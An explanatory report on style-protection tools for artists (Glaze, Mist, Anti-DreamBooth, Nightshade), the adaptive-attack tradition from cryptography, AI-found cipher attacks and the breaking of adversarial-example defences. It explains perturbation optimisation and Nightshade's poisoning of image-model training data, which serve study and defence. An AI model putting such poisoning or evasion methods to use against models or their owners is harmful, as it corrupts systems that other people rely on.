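# Adaptive attacks as the test for tools that protect artists from AI style mimicry

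## What do style-protection tools do, and what do they promise artists?

Style mimicry is the use of a generative AI model to make new images in a particular artist's style, usually without the artist's consent. Style-protection tools try to prevent this by slightly changing the pixels of a picture before the artist posts it online. The picture looks nearly the same to a person, but a model later trained on it should copy the style badly. The best-known tool is Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023 as free, closed-source software. Artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June of that year, according to the paper that describes it, *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, also date from spring 2023.

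People disagree about how to test style-protection tools. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after other people who know exactly how it works have tried and failed to break it. Some machine-learning researchers want the same test for tools that protect art. To judge whether that test is appropriate, readers need to know what the tools do to a picture and what their makers say this achieves.

### How a model comes to copy a style

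Most people who mimic artists start from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and modify. It is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021). An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder turns such a grid back into an image. The denoiser, a neural network between the two, works only on these grids. During training, it learns to predict random noise that has been added to a latent representation. Cross-attention layers make its prediction depend on the image's caption.

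Write x for the picture, E for the encoder, c for the caption, n for the noise and g for the denoiser. The noisy latent at step t is

zₜ = √aₜ · E(x) + √(1 − aₜ) · n

where aₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as t grows, so that later steps hold more noise and less picture. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to make the error

‖n − g(zₜ, t, c)‖²

as small as possible on average over pictures, steps and noise. To generate an image, the user supplies a prompt, the denoiser starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

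A base model of this kind can already imitate Van Gogh because its training data included many of his paintings with his name in the caption. Prompting with the artist's name mostly fails for a living illustrator whose work barely appears in the data, so the imitator turns to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a few images. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, call the imitator the forger, a term that can cover a firm as well as a hobbyist. The forger collects some of the artist's pictures, writes a caption for each, adds a special word such as the artist's name to the end of each caption, and trains the model on the pairs with the same error as before. The model learns to associate the special word with whatever the pictures have in common, so any prompt that ends in that word produces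 a new image in the artist's style.

DreamBooth, one fine-tuning method, changes the model's own weights and adds a second error term that keeps the model close to its old output on generic prompts, so that a handful of pictures does not overwrite everything else. LoRA, another method, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Shan and colleagues say fine-tuning takes about 20 works and 18 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card, and more recent methods can work from a single artwork. In the first widely known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave it away online.

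### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

The artist posts x + δ in place of the original picture x, where δ, the perturbation, is a small computed change to the pixels. A perturbation budget ε caps the size of this change, since few artists want to post a picture that looks damaged. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, write the cap as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no colour value may change by more than ε. In Mist the budget is 17/255, or 17 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Glaze measures the change with LPIPS, a learned score of how different two pictures look to people, and its makers set the budget at 0.05.

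Within the budget, the tool should find the δ that does the most harm to mimicry:

minimise Q(θ′) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
where θ′ = the model's weights after fine-tuning on x + δ

and Q measures how well the fine-tuned model reproduces the style. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, set out the problem in this two-level form for photographs of faces, and the form makes the difficulty plain. Inside the minimisation sits a whole training run, which the forger will carry out later, on a model and with settings that the artist can only guess. Nor does anyone have a formula for Q.

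Toolmakers get around both obstacles with stand-ins. In place of the forger's model, they use a surrogate model, usually some version of Stable Diffusion. In place of Q, they use a number that a computer can calculate immediately and that should track the damage to mimicry. The tool then repeatedly works out which way each pixel would have to move to improve that number, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls the result back inside the budget. Whether the protection carries over to the real forger depends on how good the stand-ins are.

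A tool's promise also depends on what the forger may do. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, know and can do, and what counts as their success. Shan and colleagues chose a demanding one for Glaze. Their forger, who might be a single enthusiast or a well-funded AI company, has a good base model and plenty of computing power, knows about Glaze, and can design countermeasures against it. The obvious countermeasure is purification, which means processing a protected image to remove or weaken the perturbation before training on it. Hönig and colleagues also assume that every picture the forger can find is protected, and they count mimicry as successful if a human observer would say that the new image has the artist's style.

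### Shifting the encoder's output

With Glaze, the stand-in for Q is a distance between two outputs of the encoder. The program first picks a target style T, unlike the artist's own. It ranks candidate styles by their distance from the artist's work in the encoder's output, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentile, and draws one at random. An image model then repaints the artwork in style T with the same subject and layout; call the result Ω(x, T). Finally the program searches for a perturbation that brings the encoder's output for the artwork close to its output for the repainted version:

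minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − 0.05, 0)

The second term is zero while the change stays within the budget and grows once the change exceeds it, at a rate set by α. The search runs for 500 steps, which takes a little over a minute on a good graphics card or about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

The repainting step is the main idea. Earlier tools that hide faces from recognition systems push a picture's features in any direction that makes them different. When Shan and colleagues tried two of those tools on art, they did poorly even with highly visible changes, because too much of the budget went to features such as the shape and position of objects. The repainted picture has the same content as the original, so the two differ mainly in style, and the budget goes to changing style. A forger who fine-tunes a model on the protected pictures trains it to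 link the artist's name to latent representations that lie part of the way towards T. The model should then produce an awkward blend of the two styles, or something in the other style altogether.

One mode of *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) works similarly but uses a cruder target. It pulls the encoder's output towards that of one fixed, unrelated image, by default a dense pattern made of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu found that high-contrast targets gave stronger protection and that repetitive patterns held up better after cropping and resizing. They also explain that the encoder is a good part of the model to attack because fine-tuning usually leaves it unchanged. The denoiser was trained on that encoder's output, and retraining the encoder could create a mismatch between the two. An artist can therefore often compute the perturbation against the same encoder that the forger will use, since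 models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share one.

### Raising the denoiser's error

Anti-DreamBooth uses a different stand-in, the denoiser's prediction error. Training lowers that error, so the tool searches for a δ that raises it. The aim is for a model fine-tuned on the perturbed pictures to generate distorted ones. But fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights, so a perturbation computed against the original weights may do little against the forger's final ones.

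Van Le and colleagues respond by imitating the forger's training while they compute the perturbation. Each round of their best method goes like this:

1. Copy the current surrogate model and fine-tune the copy on a few clean pictures of the person.
2. Use the copy to adjust δ so that the denoising error on x + δ rises.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed pictures, as a forger would, and start again.

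They tested it on faces. They generated six images from each fine-tuned model and asked 40 people how many were of good quality. The tool lowered the average from 4.72 to 0.42, and lowered the number that showed the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. Hönig and colleagues later found that the tool also works on artistic style, which it was not built for.

Mist also has a mode of this second kind, and a "fused" mode that adds the two objectives together. Liang and Wu compared them mainly on Van Gogh's paintings, scoring the output by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the originals. After DreamBooth fine-tuning on unprotected paintings, precision was 0.88. The encoder objective lowered it to 0.26, the denoiser objective to 0.38, and the fused mode, at its default weighting, to 0.10. Then they cropped 64 pixels off each side of the protected pictures and resized them,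 which is about the simplest purification there is. Precision rose to 0.72 under the fused mode and to 0.96 under the denoiser objective, higher than the 0.88 for unprotected paintings. Liang and Wu describe Mist as effective against cropping and resizing, based on sample images that they compared with Glaze's, but their precision scores support a much weaker claim.

This design is still in use. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) follows the Anti-DreamBooth pattern but fine-tunes only four of the surrogate's 16 cross-attention layers, those that respond most to style words rather than content words. The Glaze team also still maintains its program, and the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* page offers version 2.2, which supports recent graphics cards.

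### Nightshade

The same Chicago group also makes Nightshade, which people often mention together with Glaze although it has a different purpose. Glaze is for artists who fear that a forger will fine-tune a private copy of a model on their pictures. Nightshade is meant to disrupt companies that scrape the web to train a base model, and its effects reach everyone who uses that model.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observe in *Nightshade* that a training set of hundreds of millions of images has rather few for any one word. "Dragon" goes with about 0.05% of the images in the large public dataset they examined. Someone who wants to corrupt the word "dog" therefore has to outweigh only the dog pictures. The method takes natural photographs of dogs with ordinary captions, generates typical pictures of, say, cats, and perturbs each dog photograph until its features resemble those of a cat picture.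 Glaze uses the same kind of optimisation, but its target is another style instead of another object. About 100 such images were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL generate the wrong thing, and corrupting some 250 words in one model left it unable to produce meaningful images.

Nightshade is meant to deter companies from scraping images without permission by creating a risk that doing so will damage their models. It also relies partly on secrecy, unlike Glaze's published design. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label their treated images, because model trainers would then filter them out. Nightshade does not stop a forger from fine-tuning a model on an individual artist's work, so evidence about it is of little use for judging protection against style mimicry.

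### What Glaze's makers claimed, and how they tested it

Because no formula captures an artist's style, Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge how well the protection worked. They recruited 1,156 participants through professional networks, and 151 of them took a longer second survey that included the countermeasures. The imitations covered 13 artists: four living professionals who lent private work and nine historical painters. For each attempt, a participant saw four originals and four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

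| What the forger trained on or did | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Unprotected pictures by living artists | 4.6% |
| Protected pictures by living artists | 94.3% |
| A portfolio with only a quarter of the pictures protected | 87.2% |
| Added noise to the protected pictures, or compressed them | above 87.4% |
| Did the same, then cleaned up the generated images | above 85.3% |
| First trained the base model to resist Glaze's perturbations | above 88.7% |

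Protection also stayed above 90% when the artist's surrogate model had a different encoder from the forger's model, and against scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained on uploaded pictures using a method the researchers didn't know. In another experiment, the researchers gave the forger 20 known originals and a detection program, so the forger could leave protected pictures out of the training set. The program detected barely half of the protected pictures, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were unprotected.

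These are strong numbers, and the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, according to the University of Chicago publication list. However, artists rated the protection as successful when the imitation was a bad picture, whatever had made it bad. Noise and compression weakened the perturbation, but they also spoiled the training images, and a model trained on noisy pictures generates noisy pictures. The 85% figure therefore shows that these particular clean-up methods gave the forger poor results. It is weaker evidence of protection against a purification method that removes the perturbation and leaves the picture intact. Outside researchers went on to look for such a method.

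The result for the partly protected portfolio is the most surprising in the table, because three clean pictures in every four would seem enough to learn a style from. Shan and colleagues attribute it to the high standard for a convincing imitation, since even a small shift in style produces an incoherent mixture. Van Le and colleagues found that partial protection made little difference for faces. With four protected photographs, no face could be detected in 63% of the generated images. With one protected and three clean, the figure was 8%, against 7% with no protection at all. The two experiments differ in subject, method and measure, so they do not contradict each other outright, but an artist with years of unprotected work online should not rely too heavily on the 87%.

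The same protection method at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others. Kang and colleagues found this by protecting 300 artworks with six published methods at nine strengths each and fine-tuning a model on each protected picture. With the help of human raters, they set a minimum level of protection, at which about half of the forger's images came out either unusably distorted or no longer in the artist's style. At a moderate level of visible change, using the same setting for every artwork left 17.8% of them below that minimum on a measure of style similarity, and 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. An artist with an ordinary tool has no way to know whether a picture is one of these. The researchers' own program, PATINA, predicts how well each method and strength will protect a given artwork and picks the weakest option that should suffice. It cut those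 figures to 3.8% and 3.0%.

The Glaze team has been open about many of the tool's limits. In their paper, they concede that a forger can mimic an established artist from older works that were already in circulation before the tool existed. On the University of Chicago page that explains Glaze to artists, they call it "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and warn that a future algorithm could leave already posted art vulnerable. They describe the tool as "less or not effective" for styles that base models already know, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's, and say that the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. They therefore promise only some protection while law and regulation catch up. Elsewhere on the page they are more confident, telling artists that taking a screenshot, compressing the picture or adding noise will not break Glaze. Further down, they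 list two published attacks, the second of which, the "noisy upscaler", prompted them to release version 2.1.

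## How does cryptography decide whether a scheme is secure?

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against countermeasures they chose themselves. Cryptographers consider that kind of test only a start, because a scheme's designers are unlikely to find an attack they overlooked. The real test is whether outsiders can break the scheme, and that requires everyone to agree on what counts as a break. Cryptographers took about a century to arrive at an exact definition.

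### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article listing six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One was that the system must not need to be kept secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

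A key is a short secret that the sender and receiver share, nowadays a random string of bits. It is much better to rely on a secret key than on a secret design. Everyone who worked on the design knows it and every device contains it, so a leak can mean replacing all the devices, whereas users can replace a leaked key by picking another.

In the 1949 paper that gave cryptography its mathematical theory, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, also assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key. He defended this assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, since somebody will eventually find out how the system works. He set aside "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message, and concentrated on ciphers that the enemy can see in use. The paper grew out of a 1945 technical report, which the cryptographer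 Whitfield Diffie (2015) points out was classified.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that keeping the design of a good system secret may make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy, because doing so creates false confidence and leads to weaker designs over time. Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to judge their work as if the enemy already knew the design, but it doesn't require them to publish it. Most cryptographers publish anyway, because outsiders can check a design much more easily when they can read it.

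### A security game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a "challenger", who stands in for the honest user. One standard version is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. For a cipher with a shared key it goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a random key k and tosses a coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and receives the encryption of each one under k.
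3. The attacker sends two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and returns the result, called the challenge ciphertext.
4. The attacker may request more encryptions and then announces a guess, b′.

The attacker wins if b′ = b. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures how far they depart from chance:

Adv(A) = |2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1|

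An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1. A scheme is secure in this sense if every attacker with feasible computing time and a feasible number of queries has an advantage too small to matter. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this way of defining security in 1982. The definition is strict because the attacker chooses both messages and still must not be able to tell which one the challenger encrypted.

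Many plausible schemes fail. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. In step 2 the attacker asks for the encryption of m₀, and in step 3 they check whether the challenge ciphertext matches it. Their advantage is 1, although they have learned nothing about the key. A common repair is to draw a fresh random number r for every message m and send

c = (r, m ⊕ F(k, r))

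Here F is a keyed scrambling function, such as the standard cipher AES, and ⊕ flips the message's bits wherever F's output has a 1. The sender transmits the number r unencrypted. Encrypting the same message twice now gives two unrelated ciphertexts.

This repaired scheme fails a harder game, indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack (IND-CCA), in which the attacker may also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. The attacker flips the last bit of the challenge ciphertext and submits the result. The challenger must decrypt it and return the hidden message with its last bit flipped.

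Letting the attacker request decryptions is more realistic than it may seem. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers gave attackers something close to this. The servers returned an error message when a decrypted text had the wrong format, and about a million such replies were enough to decrypt a recorded session.

A game of this kind specifies a threat model precisely. The permitted queries define what the attacker can do, and the attacker succeeds if b′ = b. Hall and colleagues argue that a threat model should also make clear what a system does not protect against. The rules of the IND-CPA game do this. They allow no decryption queries, so a scheme that is secure in the game may still be insecure against an attacker who can obtain decryptions.

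### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In a security game, an attacker is adaptive if they choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. A non-adaptive attacker must submit all their queries at the start, but the scheme and the other rules are the same. Cryptographers use "adaptive" in this sense in the term "adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack".

"Adaptive" can also describe an analyst who reads a published design and invents a new attack against its particular weaknesses. Machine-learning researchers use "adaptive attack" in this sense, as does the rest of this report.

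The formal definition also covers such analysts, because it fixes the scheme first and then requires it to withstand every attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet who will exploit its particular quirks. A designer who shows that all known attacks fail has therefore shown much less than the definition requires. Testing can never fully establish that a scheme meets the definition, though a single good attack can show that it doesn't.

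### Security levels, and attacks that nobody can run

Trying every key works against any cipher with a short key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, which is about 10¹³ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. That speed is generous, since the largest supercomputers perform roughly that many simple arithmetic operations a second.

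A scheme's security level is the amount of computation that the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. DES, the American standard cipher from 1977, has 56-bit keys, and the imaginary machine would try them all in less than a tenth of a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a real machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

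Cryptographers call a scheme broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than its claimed security level, even if nobody could run it. In 2011, three researchers published a method for recovering a key of the full AES-128 cipher in about 2¹²⁶ steps, rather than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would still need almost three trillion years. The attack is technically a break, but AES remained in wide use.

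This strict rule is useful because attacks that are impractical at first can become practical later. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a 160-bit fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a way to do it in 2⁶⁹ steps, still far too many for anyone to carry out at the time. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. People who took the 2005 result seriously had twelve years to replace SHA-1. The rule also spares cryptographers from arguing about how much money an attacker has.

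For ciphers like AES, analysts also measure how close attacks come to breaking the full cipher. These ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Analysts attack versions with fewer rounds, and the safety margin is the number of rounds between the longest version they can break and the full cipher. AES-128 has 10 rounds, and attacks break versions with up to 7. A 2011 method applies to all 10, but it is little more than a streamlined search through all the keys.

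Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on the 7-round version, which the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found almost on its own. Like earlier attacks of this type, it looks up values in a huge stored table of intermediate results. The previous best method had to try 256 possibilities at one stage. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after other savings the attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the old one. It is still impractical, because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and it does not change the safety margin in rounds.

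The model made a much bigger difference to LEA, a cipher for small devices that has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. LEA still has a margin of 11 rounds, but the 13-round attack is no longer just theoretical. Designers have no formula for how large a margin is enough. They weigh the record of past attacks against speed, since every extra round makes the cipher slower.

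### Public competitions

By the mid-1990s, DES needed a successor. Its algorithm was public, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design it and the reasons for some design choices were secret, so people suspected for years that it had a hidden weakness. In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an open competition to choose the replacement.

Fifteen designs from around the world entered the first round in 1998, and the competing teams, who had a strong incentive to find flaws, attacked each other's work. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where it was presented. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999. Nobody had broken any of the finalists, so NIST chose among them based on safety margin, speed and ease of implementation. It judged that the finalist Serpent had a high safety margin and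 that Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had an adequate one. Rijndael was faster in software, and NIST chose it in 2000. It became AES the following year.

NIST used the same approach to prepare for quantum computers. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that in 1994 Peter Shor discovered an efficient way to recover the primes on a quantum computer. In 2016 NIST asked for "post-quantum" schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. It published 69 entries for scrutiny the next year.

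One of them was SIKE, whose underlying design dated from 2011. In early July 2022, NIST picked four other schemes to standardise and kept SIKE for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack on a version of SIKE that was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128. The attack recovered the secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

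In SIKE, each user's secret is a map between two elliptic curves. To agree on a shared key, users had to reveal where their maps send certain points. Cryptographers had worried about this extra information, and in 2017 one of them used it against variants of the scheme with unusual settings, but nobody knew how to use it against SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru saw that they could reconstruct the map from the revealed points using a theorem in pure geometry that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The attack does not work on related schemes that keep such points private.

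It is fair to call this a success, since the competition exposed the flaw before NIST standardised SIKE. The case also shows that the value of a clean record depends on who has tried to break the scheme and with what tools. In June 2022, SIKE had been under public scrutiny for eleven years and no known attack came close to breaking it, so its record looked like that of a secure scheme. But fewer people had studied it than had studied AES, and the decisive idea came from a part of mathematics that most cryptographers did not know.

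Researchers can now use AI to look for attacks. NIST is running another competition for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK is built on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker if someone could find one efficiently, and the model did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

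Larger versions of HAWK are still out of reach, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security level, but Anthropic notes that this would remove many of HAWK's advantages. This is a clear example of an adaptive attack, since it exploits a feature of HAWK and doesn't affect the other candidates. It also suggests that two years of review by human experts is weaker evidence of security than it seemed. By the same reasoning, the episode provides some evidence that AES is secure, because the same model produced a billion tokens of output and only sped up an impractical attack on a shortened version of it.

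### What a security proof adds

Shannon saw two ways to become confident that a cipher is hard to break. A designer can study every general method of attack and build the cipher to resist them, or can build it so that breaking it requires solving another problem known to take a lot of work. Competitions are an organised form of the first approach. Modern security proofs follow the second by showing how to turn any attacker who wins the game into a program that solves the other problem.

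The randomised scheme from earlier has a short proof of this kind. Suppose F were a truly random function, with outputs that nobody can predict. Each fresh r would then hide its message completely. The attacker could learn something only if the challenger happened to use the challenge's r for another message too. With q requested encryptions, the chance of that is at most q/2¹²⁸, since AES works on 128-bit blocks. The real F is not random, so the attacker might also gain by noticing the difference. Altogether:

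Adv(A) ≤ 2 · Adv(F) + q/2¹²⁸

where Adv(F) is the best advantage that anyone with similar resources can have in telling F apart from a random function. After a trillion encryptions the last term is still only about 2⁻⁸⁸. An attacker who wins this game by any worthwhile amount has therefore found a way to tell AES from a random function.

Nobody has proved whether an attacker with feasible computing power could break AES. The evidence that they can't is a quarter of a century of failed attempts. A proof that a system is secure if AES is secure is still very useful, because analysts can concentrate on AES instead of examining every system that uses it. But the system's security then depends on an unproven assumption about AES.

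The one-time pad is a famous exception. It combines each message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. Shannon proved that it reveals nothing about the message except its length, however much computing power the enemy has, but few people can distribute that much key. Encryption with a short, reusable key needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Whether any exist is an open problem, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Cryptography* notes. A proof that they do would also settle the P versus NP question, probably the best-known open problem in computer science.

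Proofs also don't cover attacks outside the game. Before it worked on mathematics, Claude Mythos Preview had found many weaknesses in widely used cryptographic software. These came from programming mistakes, while the algorithms, and presumably the proofs about them, were sound.

### Publishing an attack, or holding it back

All of this depends on people publishing their attacks. Papers that only break a system were once controversial but are now common at security conferences, according to Hall and colleagues. Most of the field thinks attacks should be published eventually. Some researchers release everything at once, which is called full disclosure. More often they practise coordinated disclosure, telling the people responsible for the system first and publishing after a delay that allows time for repairs. Anthropic did this with its attack on HAWK, which it sent to the designers in June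 2026 and published in July with code that others could run.

Publication also lets other people check whether an attack is real. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A theoretical speed-up like the one on AES is much harder. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES speed-up was correct.

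This norm came under strain in December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic had published another result, a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice-based schemes that independent cryptographers judged impractical. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the agency cited private disclosures from AI companies. The prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

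On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. But in the same statement they defended looking for weaknesses with the field's traditional argument, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

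For support they cited an article that Goldwasser, the co-inventor of the security game, had published the day before, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when others need time to respond. But she opposes slowing down the research itself, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her view is the conventional one among cryptographers.

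The companies and Goldwasser therefore agree on a good deal. The sharper conflict is with the NSA's reported plans. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

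Coordinated disclosure ordinarily involves keeping a method secret for a while, but it is unusual that the companies have neither given a publication date nor named the affected schemes. Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the reassurances are justified. If the companies can recover keys, they could prove it without revealing their method by recovering a key that someone else has chosen. If the weaknesses are more like the one in 7-round AES, there is no such simple demonstration, and other cryptographers will have to wait for the details.

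## How did machine learning come to test defences with attacks built against them?

Machine-learning researchers began to want the kind of test cryptographers use after years of publishing failed defences for image classifiers. Most of the papers reported that known attacks did not work against the defences. Other researchers then studied how each defence worked and broke it with a new attack. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who did much of this work, later joined Hönig and Rando in attacking style-protection tools.

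### Adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker can make a classifier err by changing a picture so little that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. For a classifier f and a picture x with the correct label y, it is a picture x′ with

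‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

To find one, the attacker picks a loss L that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Proj brings the result back within the budget ε. This method, projected gradient descent, is still the starting point for most attacks on classifiers. Its usual form requires the attacker to know the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access.

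In research on classifiers, the attacker adds the perturbation, and the defender tries to build a classifier that withstands it or a detector that finds it. Art protection follows almost the same loop of defence and attack, but with the roles reversed. The artist adds the perturbation to make the forger's model go wrong, and an "attack" is anything the forger does to make the perturbation harmless.

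### Three studies of failed defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. An attacker who knew everything about a detector could evade all ten. Five made the attacker's job no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector was a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker who targeted it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

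Another detector worked on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the pixels around the border of those images are almost always black and the attacks of the time changed them. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between natural and adversarial pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, except two that came with mathematical proofs, so the researchers could not be accused of picking easy targets. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to the standard loop, but adversarial examples still existed and a different search could find them.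 The researchers' attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier the right labels for them. The better-known version still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the researchers got around all thirteen defences they examined, which came from three top conferences. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied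 to the researchers and confirmed the results.

The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020. In every row, the attacker could change each colour value by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resize and pad the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Clean the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
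| Encode each colour as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Keep only the strongest tenth of the signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Use one detector per class, each with adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The defence in the last row is the most instructive because it shows that even careful designers can greatly overestimate their own work. Its designers had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. But the designers' attack had one weakness. It could raise every detector's score together and so leave the classifier's decision unchanged. Correcting this reduced the defence's accuracy by a third.

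Carlini co-wrote all three studies, and the field has depended heavily on him. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more defences of image classifiers than everyone else's papers combined. Anyone can check an adversarial example by feeding the picture to the classifier and looking at the output, so depending on his work doesn't require trusting his judgement.

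### What the researchers took from cryptography

The main recommendation of the 2017 study of detectors was to test a defence against someone who knows how it works. This amounts to Kerckhoffs's principle, although the study does not mention cryptography. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for researchers and reviewers, makes the connection explicit by citing Kerckhoffs and describing open design as a cornerstone of cryptography.

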